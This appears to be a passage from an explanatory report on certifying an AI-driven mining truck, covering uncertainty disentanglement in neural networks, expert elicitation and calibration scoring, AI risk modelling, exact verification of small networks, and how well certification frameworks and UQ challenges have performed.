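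The labels are still useful within a given model, where Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend them as a practical way to show which uncertainties someone could reduce. But an assessor should not read "aleatory" as a fact about the mine, because it may only mean that nobody has bought a meter to measure the quantity.

Whether uncertainty is reducible can depend on the kind of data collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not random, does not shrink with any amount of data from normal deployment, and disappears after a single observation of another kind. Suppose the truck's network either always detects people in fog or never does, and the assessor thinks each equally likely. A million demands in clear air would leave that belief at 50%, while one foggy trial would settle it. The proof implies that no classification can satisfy two common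 definitions of epistemic uncertainty. One measures how much an answer depends on which possibility is true, so it treats the uncertainty about fog as entirely epistemic. The other counts only uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, so it excludes the uncertainty about fog. Before paying for more tests, the company therefore has to ask which test would reduce the doubt.

### Learned systems that report the two separately

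*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers want an AI system, such as the truck's, to distinguish random variation from lack of knowledge. If the network is unsure because an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, a person could identify it. If something hides the object, a person looking at the same picture would do no better, so the system needs a new picture.

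A common method trains several networks on the same task and compares their answers. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 when the network is certain and 1 bit when it says 50%. The method calculates:

total uncertainty = entropy of the networks' average answer

random variation = average of the networks' separate entropies

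lack of knowledge = total uncertainty − random variation

Suppose ten networks each estimate the probability that a shape is a person. If all ten output 50%, the formula attributes the entire one bit of uncertainty to random variation. If five output 100% and five output 0%, the average is still 50%, but the formula attributes the entire bit to lack of knowledge.

Ten networks that have never seen fog might also all output 50%, and the formula would then indicate no lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* states more generally that the measure is meaningful only if the model's assumptions, including its prior, are sound.

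Specialists disagree on how to describe the case of five against five. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a critical review of these definitions, finds that the case counts as the greatest possible lack of knowledge if the term means disagreement. Under another definition, lack of knowledge shrinks as possibilities are eliminated, and here it is close to zero because only two possibilities remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds contradictions in the division between random variation and lack of knowledge, and proposes a replacement.

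Experiments have mostly found that the methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, 2022) found, unexpectedly, that the two estimates affected each other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods allow a split like the one above. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between their two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

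Some correlation between random variation and lack of knowledge is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones and networks therefore have fewer ambiguous examples to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues used a second formula for separating the two and estimated the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45.

de Jong and colleagues object that correlation alone is poor evidence of failure. If the two real uncertainties rise together, accurate estimates should too. They therefore changed one at a time. In the first experiment, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change the lack of knowledge and leave the variation alone. In the second, they gave between 0% and 100% of the training images random labels, which should do the reverse. They scored each method from the resulting correlations, with 0 as a perfect split. A method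 that simply reported total uncertainty twice would score about 0.5.

The tests covered four ways of producing varied predictions on four datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.46 with the entropy formula, only a little better than no split, and from 0.51 to 0.73 with the main alternative formula. Most estimates rose when they should have, but also changed when they should have stayed constant.

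An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did better. Its estimate of lack of knowledge hardly responded to random labels (correlation 0.015), but its estimate of random variation still failed because it was strongly correlated with the amount of training data (0.947).

That partly contradicts Mucsányi and colleagues, and the most likely explanation is that the two teams prepared their networks differently. Mucsányi and colleagues started from already trained networks. When de Jong and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the score worsened from 0.33 to 0.55, no better than reporting the total twice, and the measured lack of knowledge was very small. Networks that start from the same trained weights probably stay too similar for their predictions to differ much. If the truck's developers start from trained networks too, the assessor should give the split no weight.

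Even the good result is about averages over a whole dataset, but the truck has to act on each individual image. De Jong and colleagues conclude that such estimates "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box".

Two separate tools may do better than one formula. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a detector that measures how far an image lies from the training images, and the correlation between the two estimates fell to 0.15. However, they tuned and tested the detector on the same kind and severity of image damage, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. A detector tuned on light fog might do no better than other methods in thick fog. Manchingal and colleagues report that networks which output ranges or sets of probabilities were better at flagging unfamiliar images. This is useful for a monitor but doesn't show that the two estimates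 move independently.

Total uncertainty was more dependable in the benchmark. On ImageNet, it still separated right answers from wrong ones when image damage had cut accuracy below 25%, though on CIFAR-10 it got worse as accuracy fell. If the truck stops whenever the network is unsure, whatever the reason, it does not need to separate random variation from lack of knowledge.

### Deciding without a reliable split

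Analysts can test whether a disputed label matters by classifying the doubtful inputs first as random variation, then as lack of knowledge, and comparing the resulting decisions. PNNL, a US government laboratory, set out to do this in 2012 with a study of nuclear plant safety margins. It cited the view that ambiguity about the labels is unimportant if it doesn't affect what decision-makers learn from a study.

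For the truck, the comparison can cover every possible split between random variation and lack of knowledge. Suppose the engineers can justify an average failure risk of 1 in 1,000 per demand, but not a particular split. If the risk is all random variation, the truck has a known failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If it is all lack of knowledge, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the truck always fails, and otherwise it never fails.

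| Question | Known rate | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Will the next demand fail? | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Will 1,000 demands pass without a failure? | 37% | 99.9% |
| Will two trucks with the same network both fail on their next demand? | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

Every other split gives an answer between these. The worst split depends on the question. The known rate is worse for a long run without failures and the all-or-nothing case is worse for two trucks, so an assessor cannot use one pessimistic split for every question.

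The cautious Bayesian method can use the average risk as the only belief the engineers state, then assume whichever split between random variation and lack of knowledge is worst for the question at hand. If the decision concerns only the next demand, a single predictive probability is enough.

The statistical approach can offer two kinds of guarantee. The first limits the chance that the next stop is longer than every stop tested. If ten stops are a fair sample, that chance is 1 in 11, whatever the shape of the distribution, and reducing it to 1 in 1,000 takes 999 stops. The second gives 95% confidence that the longest stop tested covers 99.9% of all stops, which takes 2,995 stops. The first guarantee is weaker because its 1 in 1,000 is an average across companies that run the same test. About 37% of companies that ran 999 trials would end up with a limit that more than 1 stop in 1,000 exceeds.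 An assessor might accept the first guarantee when approving one truck for a short trial, but should ask for the second when approving a fleet for ten years.

Under QMU's direct-sum rule, reclassifying a metre of uncertainty from variation to ignorance leaves the total unchanged, so the truck fails either way. Probability boxes do depend on the split, and even a partial split can narrow the bounds a great deal. Chowdhary and Dupuis (2018), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, calculate bounds over every distribution within a set distance of the analyst's best guess, measured by relative entropy. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, relative entropy is the square of the shift between their means divided by twice the square of the standard deviation, so the 5 m fog allowance gives 25 ÷ 18, or 1.39.

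If the assessor treats the whole distribution of stops as unknown within that distance, the highest possible failure rate q satisfies:

q ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)] = 1.39

Here p is the clear-weather rate of 1 in 32,000, and q is 18%. If the assessor accepts the bell curve and its standard deviation as known and treats only the shift as uncertain, the highest rate is 1 in 100. Chowdhary and Dupuis recommend this kind of mixed treatment, which applies pessimistic assumptions only to what is unknown. The narrower bound is only as reliable as the justification for the bell curve.

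In an assurance case, the company can instead limit its claim to clear weather. That claim does not depend on whether uncertainty about fog is random variation or lack of knowledge, provided that something reliably stops the truck when fog arrives. If the argument does depend on separating the two, the company should state the separation as a subclaim so that reviewers can challenge it. A narrower claim also suits an assessor who relies on development controls and runtime monitors, because a visibility meter triggers the same stop however the uncertainty is classified.

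Several decisions about the truck therefore stay the same whether the assessor labels the doubt as random variation or lack of knowledge. Work in fog remains unapproved, and a single supervised demand carries the same average risk. But how much of the doubt is shared affects the size of the first fleet, the credit for a backup that shares the AI's weaknesses, the value of more tests and the response to a first failure.

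Chowdhary and Dupuis suggest that in regulation the interested parties negotiate the best-guess model, the range of alternatives and the required performance before anyone collects data. For the mine, the company and the assessor would have to agree on whether a 5 m allowance is large enough before either has seen the truck brake in fog.

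## How far can engineering judgement be trusted?

The engineers' 5 m allowance for fog and their 90% figure are both opinions. All five approaches need opinions like these, either about how well the tests match the mine's real work or about how much to allow for untested conditions. With any of the approaches, somebody first has to think of the hazards and decide when to stop looking for more.

There is no formula for when to stop looking for hazards, but two teams can roughly estimate how many they have missed by listing the truck's hazards separately. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 hazards are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if the teams work independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, its 15 are about half of the total. That suggests there are 30 hazards, of which the teams have found 25. If people trained at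 the same company tend to think of the same hazards, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

### Ways to ask for an opinion

Expert elicitation is a structured way to turn specialists' judgement into probabilities or ranges. In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior engineer to sway the rest, but a panel that agrees after several rounds may still be wrong.

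In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts first write down their own judgements in private. A facilitator then leads an open discussion, and the group settles on one distribution that an impartial observer who had heard the discussion could reasonably hold.

Neither procedure requires anyone to check whether the experts are good at this, but the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, does. Experts answer separately, and those who do better on questions with known answers get more weight. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method of its type but fairly demanding to carry out.

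### Scoring two engineers

Suppose an analyst asks a panel ten questions about earlier trucks, such as how far one model took to stop on wet clay. The analyst has the answers in old test records and the panel does not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The outer two form a 90% range. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true values should fall into four bands in known proportions:

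| | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in ten questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Engineer A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Engineer B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. To score calibration, the analyst compares the observed share of answers in each band, s, with the expected share, p, over N questions:

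2N × the sum over the bands of s × ln(s ÷ p)

The result is 1.5 for A and 12.3 for B. Each expert's calibration score is the approximate chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The scores are 0.68 for A and 0.006 for B.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes the span of everyone's percentiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. Suppose this gives 26 m to 74 m for the stop on wet clay. A's three percentiles were 40, 50 and 60 m, while B's were 45, 50 and 55 m. With r as the share of the span that each band covers, the information score is:

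the sum over the bands of p × ln(p ÷ r)

A's information score is 0.52, and B's is 1.11 because B's range is half as wide. If the other nine questions give the same information scores, multiplying each engineer's calibration score by their information score gives 0.35 for A and 0.007 for B. A therefore gets 98% of the weight that the two engineers share. Analysts usually set a minimum calibration score too, which might leave B with no weight.

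B may have been unlucky, however. Four of the true values were above B's ranges, and if all the tests took place in one unusually wet winter, that one surprise could explain all four. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. Calleo also estimates that 18 to 21 questions in three real studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A similar reduction would leave B with the equivalent of about six independent questions. B's calibration score would then be 0.06 and B's share of the weight about 13%, though Calleo cautions that conclusions about individual experts depend on how the analyst models the dependence.

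### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. The true values were concentrated at the very bottom and very top of the distributions the experts gave, so the experts' ranges were generally too narrow.

In one study, 20 experts on ice sheets each answered 16 calibration questions. Their 90% ranges contained the true value in 173 to 192 of the 320 cases (54% to 60%). The count is uncertain because 19 true values lie on the edge of a range after rounding. One expert's ranges contained at least 14 of the 16 true values, and another's contained at most 4. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate across 33 earlier studies.

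If the truck engineers were similarly overconfident, their 90% confidence might need to be lowered to 60%. The cautious Bayesian calculation would then give 79% confidence after 1,000 clean demands instead of 95.7%, and the truck would need 2,820 clean demands to pass.

But the panels in these collections dealt with subjects such as ice sheets, volcanic eruptions and invasive carp, so their results provide little direct evidence of how well engineers judge the reliability of braking systems or software, let alone a trained network. The company would need a record of its own engineers' past claims.

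Such a record would have to be long. The truck needs a prior confidence of at least 89% to pass after its 1,000 demands. To show with 95% confidence that the engineers' "90%" claims are right at least 89% of the time, the assessor would need a record of 26 earlier systems in a row on which they were right. Engineers who are right exactly 90% of the time would have only a 6% chance of achieving this. Someone would also have to establish the real failure rate of each earlier system, which could take thousands of demands.

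Critics of the classical model make a similar complaint about its usual ten questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Ten questions can therefore expose someone as overconfident as B, but they cannot distinguish an engineer who is right 90% of the time when claiming 90% confidence from one who is right 85% of the time.

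### Does it help to favour the better experts?

The simplest alternative to performance weights is to weight every expert equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two methods on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Researchers seldom learn the true answers to the questions a panel was formed to address, so Colson and Cooke tested the methods on the calibration questions instead. They set the weights using 80% of these questions, scored the combined opinion on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split.

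Performance weights had a better overall score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would happen about once in 1,000 times. The advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted opinions about twice as informative, although their calibration scores were about 25% lower.

Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, because calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands. For a certifier, though, a reliable upper limit matters more than a narrow range. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for the truck, unless the calibration questions show that an expert is badly overconfident.

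Earlier tests of performance weights gave mixed results. In 2008 Robert Clemen found that they did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been chance, and Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Both analyses left out one question at a time and predicted its answer using weights based on the other questions. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is unfair to performance weights, and illustrate why with a coin example.

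Suppose one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, and the coin then lands on heads and tails equally often. Both experts deserve the same weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. Leaving out a head likewise gives that head a chance of only 32%, so this kind of test always makes the weighting method look worse than it is. The objection to the test is sound, but it comes from the classical model's inventor and a colleague, and agreement from independent researchers would strengthen it.

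Asking experts for ranges may matter more than choosing how to weight them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared several ways of getting one best estimate from a panel. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median was 46% better than combining their individual medians. Weighting the experts by their performance raised the improvement to 65%. An assessor without time to score the engineers can still get most of the benefit by asking them for ranges.

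Choosing an expert for the accuracy of their best guesses would also be a mistake. Nane and Cooke found only a weak relationship between how close experts' medians came to the truth and how well calibrated their ranges were.

### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident in 1986, estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that the higher estimates came from engineers and the lowest from managers. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

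If the risk per flight were 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two Shuttles in 135 flights would be 39%, but at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 it would be less than one in a million. The two losses therefore rule out the managers' figure, although the 95% confidence interval for the rate is still wide, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

An analyst who had combined the two extreme estimates in 1985 could have reached very different answers:

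| Method | Combined risk per flight |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 1 in 200 |
| Average their logarithms | 1 in 3,200 |
| Average the number of flights per loss | 1 in 50,000 |

Of the three apparently neutral compromises, averaging the probabilities came closest to the actual rate because the high estimate dominates the average. This is usually the safer choice when one estimate is much higher than another.

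The Shuttle case shows that competent people in one organisation can disagree about risk by a factor of a thousand, and that the people responsible for the schedule may be the optimists. It doesn't prove that engineers are good judges of risk in general. People remember the case because it ended badly, and NASA changed the vehicle after both accidents, so the risk was not the same on all 135 flights. The truck's assessor should find out who gave the 90%, and whether anyone at the company gave a lower figure, because the people who write a safety argument are under the same schedule pressure.

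### When experts share the same evidence

A second opinion is worth much less if it rests on the same evidence as the first. Suppose the odds that the truck is good start at even, and an engineer whose judgement is reliable says 90%. The odds become 9 to 1. If another equally reliable engineer reaches 90% from entirely separate evidence, the assessor can multiply by nine again:

9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8%

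If both engineers read the same report and drew the same conclusion from it, the second opinion adds nothing and the prior stays at 90%. Treating them as independent would raise it to 98.8%. The cautious Bayesian calculation requires 95% confidence, so the truck would pass before any testing. Treating five such engineers as independent would bring the odds to about 59,000 to 1, even if they had all copied the same mistake.

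The ice-sheet study shows how often experts can be wrong together. On one question, the true value was at or beyond the top of the 90% range for 18 of the 20 experts. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. The same answers surprised most of the experts, so recruiting another 20 with similar training would probably not have helped much.

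Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, so enormous errors are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. His simulations show that an average of values like these may never stabilise, however many an analyst collects, because one extreme estimate can outweigh all the sensible ones.

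The assessor should therefore count separate bodies of evidence rather than people. If one truck engineer relies on the simulation results and another on the service history of an older model, their agreement gives the assessor more reason to trust their judgement. If both rely on the 1,000 staged demands, the assessor should count their judgements as one opinion.

### Eliciting risks from AI

Researchers have begun to apply the same procedures to harm from general-purpose AI, where data are even scarcer. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to make the estimates easier to examine by breaking a risk into parts. They apply this mainly to cyber attacks by people using AI.

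For each attack scenario, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They first make these estimates for attackers with little or no help from AI. They then choose a test problem and ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve that problem but nothing harder. Repeating this for about five problems of increasing difficulty links a system's test results to the estimated damage.

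The experts follow a modified Delphi procedure called IDEA. They estimate alone, discuss their answers as a group, and revise them privately. The organisers then combine the results. For every quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

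Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers by taking all the values in each simulated run from a single expert. This matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about every step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each a 90% chance of success while another gives each 50%. The first expert's estimates imply a 59% chance that the whole attack succeeds and the second's imply 3%, which average to 31%. Averaging their estimates at each step first would give 0.7⁵, or 17%, which neither expert's reasoning supports.

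To check their process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for those three, then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false ones. The team takes this as a sign that the process works as planned, at least for cyber attacks. The result is encouraging, but a reviewer who misses more than half of such errors could still catch three out of three. The test also shows only that he could spot deliberate distortions, and he might miss honest mistakes in the other nine because he would make them too.

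Because suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and averaged their answers. The simulated panel's estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. When the panel judged the same AI systems using two different sets of test problems, its answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This suggests the panel was consistent, but its answers could still be wrong. Because one model played all five specialists, they may also share its errors, which would make their average closer to one opinion than to five.

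Calibration questions could help show which language models deserve weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weighting to groups of them. It reports that equal averaging works well when all the models are strong but becomes fragile when some are unreliable, and that calibration questions help to identify the unreliable ones. Those questions had known answers, however, so the result doesn't show that the models that scored best would be best at judging a new kind of attack.

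Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and that data on real harm from AI are too scarce to validate their estimates. They propose to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, then compare the predictions with the results. They also warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when rare attacks cause most of the damage.

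### Hazards with no known answers

The most serious objection to scoring engineers on calibration questions is that nobody can write such questions for a hazard that has never occurred. An engineer who predicts stopping distances well may be a poor judge of how a network will respond to a person crouching in fog. Scoring the engineer on familiar questions could even make things worse, because a good score lends authority to the engineer's answers about unfamiliar hazards while providing little evidence that they are right.

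Supporters of elicitation reply that an assessor who refuses to ask experts for a judgement still makes one, but doesn't write it down. If the assessor rejects the engineers' 5 m allowance for fog because no one can verify it, and leaves fog out of the sum, the allowance is effectively 0 m. The truck's margin of 12 m then exceeds its 8.7 m allowance for variation, so the truck passes. A reviewer can at least challenge a written 5 m and ask what would happen if it were 8 m.

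The reply is convincing when the assessor intends to approve the truck for work in fog, but less so when the assessor could refuse. An assessor who keeps the truck out of fog does not need to know how far it would slide there, and a bad estimate could make the restriction look unnecessary. Elicitation is most useful for deciding which tests to pay for and for conditions the mine cannot avoid.

The company can also turn new tests into calibration questions. Before the first trials in fog, each engineer could write down a 90% range for the average stopping distance and another for the distance at which the network will recognise a person. If fog adds 9 m to the average stopping distance when the engineers had allowed at most 5 m, their other allowances probably need to be wider too, including those for conditions that nobody can test.

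## Have certification frameworks been shown to work?

Comparing the engineers' ranges with the first fog trials would show how much to trust their judgement. A similar check for a certification framework compares its decisions with how the systems later perform. A framework works if the systems it approves meet their targets in service as often as predicted, and if it doesn't refuse too many safe ones. The second condition is needed because a framework could avoid issuing any wrong certificates by refusing every truck.

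### Why a track record takes so long to build

Suppose a framework's supporters claim that fewer than 5% of its certificates are wrong. The zero-failure formula applies, with certified systems in place of staged demands. To back the claim with 95% confidence, the supporters need 59 certified systems, all of which prove sound. The systems must be independent, so ten trucks that share one braking network count as one system.

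Finding out whether each system is sound also takes time. An observer who required 2,995 demands in service without a failure would wrongly reject about a quarter of the trucks that fail only once in 10,000 demands. Watching 10,000 demands and allowing up to four failures is fairer. A truck that fails once in 10,000 demands passes this check 99.6% of the time, while a truck just over its limit passes less than 3% of the time. At fifty demands a day, the check takes 200 days per system.

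That would be manageable if 59 different braking systems existed. Showing that a driverless car system causes deaths no more often than human drivers do takes 275 million miles without a death, so 59 systems would need about 16 billion miles. Showing that an aircraft type meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour takes three billion hours without the failure in question. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of that type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to log those hours.

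Exposing a bad framework takes much less evidence. Suppose a framework's supporters claim that 95% of its certificates are right, and an observer learns the truth about 40 certified systems. If that claim is true, the observer would find six or more wrong certificates only 1.4% of the time. If 20% of the certificates are wrong, the observer would find six or more 84% of the time.

Wrong refusals are harder to find because a refused system normally doesn't enter service. Someone would have to keep testing refused systems, in simulation or under close supervision, to learn which ones were safe.

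The share of wrong certificates also depends on who applies. The rule that requires 2,995 clean tests approves 74% of trucks that fail once in 10,000 demands and 5% of trucks that only just miss the target. If half the applicants are good and half just miss, about 6% of the certificates are wrong. If only one applicant in ten is good, 38% are wrong under the same rule, with the same 95% confidence. A good record with experienced aircraft manufacturers is therefore weak evidence of how a framework would do with a new company's first driverless truck.

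### Exact answers for very small networks

A certification framework can be tested without waiting for a service record if the true failure rate is already known. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate that rate exactly for a small enough network. The program uses a verification tool to check whether a range of inputs contains any unsafe input and whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the program splits the range in half and checks each half the same way. It stops when every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The failure rate is the share of the original range that the unsafe pieces cover.

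Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, used exact counting to check RoMA, which estimates failure rates by fitting a bell curve to a network's scores. Their comparison is the source of the claim that RoMA is accurate to within 1%. Levy and Perl give the impression that the check covered ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each. In fact, exact counting failed to finish within 24 hours on all five of the ACAS Xu networks that Levy and colleagues tried. The known answers come from six artificial networks with two or five inputs:

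| Inputs | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 minutes |
| 2 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 minutes |
| 5 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 minutes |
| 5 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 minutes |

RoMA took seven to eight minutes on each of the six cases, so exact counting was faster on two of them. RoMA is faster on larger networks. It produced estimates for the ACAS Xu networks in 10 to 15 minutes.

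The 1% is an absolute difference in percentage points. On the most reliable network, RoMA underestimated the failure rate by 0.96 points, or 9% of the true rate, making the network look safer than it was. The truck's maximum allowed failure rate is only 0.1%. With the same absolute error, a network that fails on 1.05% of inputs would be estimated to fail on 0.09% and would pass, despite failing about ten times as often as allowed.

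None of the six networks fails on fewer than one input in ten, so the comparison doesn't support using RoMA for failure rates of 1 in 1,000 or below. The error may well shrink as failures become rarer, as ordinary sampling error does, but the comparison can't show this. It also doesn't show that the bell curve helps, because counting the failures among 1,000 random inputs would estimate a rate of 10.6% with a typical error of about one percentage point.

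Even the exact answers are uncertain by at least as much as the truck's allowance. Marzari and colleagues had themselves counted the failures of the three two-input networks, and got 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. Their figures differ from those of Levy and colleagues by 0.10 to 0.22 percentage points, perhaps because the two programs round the inputs differently.

For the ACAS Xu networks, Marzari and colleagues used an approximate method that gives a range for the failure rate with at least 99% confidence. All five of RoMA's estimates fall inside these ranges, but the ranges are wide. For one network, RoMA estimates a failure rate of 0.82% and the range runs from 0.45% to 5.01%, so the true rate could be six times the estimate.

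Levy and colleagues also checked their method against a known answer for two versions of a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. They replaced each letter of a sentence with every other letter to imitate typing errors. From 500 sentences with 500 altered copies each, they estimated that the models kept the right answer 94.44% and 93.94% of the time. Working through every typing error in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates were close even though the scores did not follow a bell curve, which suggests that their accuracy came mostly from the sampling. These models also fail far more often than 1 in 1,000.

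A harder test of RoMA now looks possible. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a program that calculates guaranteed limits on how often an ACAS Xu network gives each answer when two of its inputs vary slightly. It took 21 seconds per problem on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program on better hardware. Researchers could run RoMA on the problems with true failure rates around 1 in 1,000 or lower and report its error on each as a fraction of the true rate.

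### What happened when expert teams shared the same data

If a framework gives different answers when different teams apply it to the same problem, at least some of those answers are wrong. NASA and Sandia have each given a common problem to several teams of uncertainty specialists. The problems involved conventional engineering models without machine learning, but data were scarce in much the same way as for the truck.

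*The NASA Langley Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge*, by Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, presents a problem designed with high-consequence systems in mind. It concerns the flight controls of a scaled-down test aircraft. NASA invited more than 100 experts in 2013, and eleven groups took part. One task was to narrow down eight unknown quantities in part of the model using very little data. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026), which still uses the problem as a benchmark, reports 25 observations for fitting the model and another 25 for checking it.

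The teams then ranked the uncertain inputs by their effect on the results and chose four for NASA to describe more precisely. They used the extra information to recalculate the range of possible failure probabilities.

In *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge*, Crespo (2016) reported that the teams' results varied considerably. The teams disagreed about which inputs mattered most, so they could use their four requests for different things. Each early choice of method or setting also changed everything calculated after it. Teams that simulated too few random cases could miss a whole peak in the distribution and report a range that was too narrow. Crespo warned against treating a narrower range as a better result.

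NASA even told the teams which inputs varied at random, which were fixed but unknown, and which were a mixture. Like real assessors, the mine's assessor has to classify the inputs without this help, and assessors may also disagree about the classification.

In *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, Hu describes an invented company that stores a "mystery liquid" in pressurized tanks. During routine safety testing, a measurement on one tank exceeded its specification. For Sandia's problem, teams received test data and a working computer model. They had to predict the probability of failure at the maximum load, judge how credible their prediction was, and finally help the company decide whether to replace its tanks.

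The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge drew seven responses, whose estimated failure probabilities varied by orders of magnitude. Some participants would have replaced the tanks, some would have kept them, and others reached no decision. *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* (Schroeder, Hu and colleagues, 2016) compared the five responses that a journal later published and found significant differences in how the teams approached every part of the work.

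Disagreement this large shows that some estimates are wrong, even when the right answer is unknown. If one team says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The cause of the spread is less clear. The teams chose their own methods, so the spread combines differences between methods with differences between the people using them. A framework that fixed more of the choices in advance might produce closer agreement. Testing this would require several teams to apply the same framework to the same file separately. Even if they agreed, they could all be wrong, because a mistake in the framework could affect every team's answer.

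Crespo advised decision-makers to accept an inconclusive result when the evidence is poor, and to provide the resources to improve the evidence. That advice is sound for a single case, but a framework also has to approve safe systems, and one that returned "inconclusive" for most applicants would keep too many of them out of service.

### Approvals that turned out to be wrong

Bishop and colleagues treat the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of failed safety assessments. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The fleet had flown far fewer than ten million hours by then, but even with that many, two crashes would be a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 200 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami overwhelmed the defences of a nuclear plant that its operators and regulators had judged safe, and three reactors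 melted down.

Bishop and colleagues list several ways a safety claim can be false. An assumption may be wrong, the hazard analysis may omit something, or someone may make a mistake in building the argument. The calculation of the failure probability does not account for any of these, so making it more precise would not reveal them.

The two cases show that careful, expensive assessments can go badly wrong. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody lists the approvals from the same years that held up. Bishop and colleagues themselves think wrong claims are usually not very dangerously wrong.

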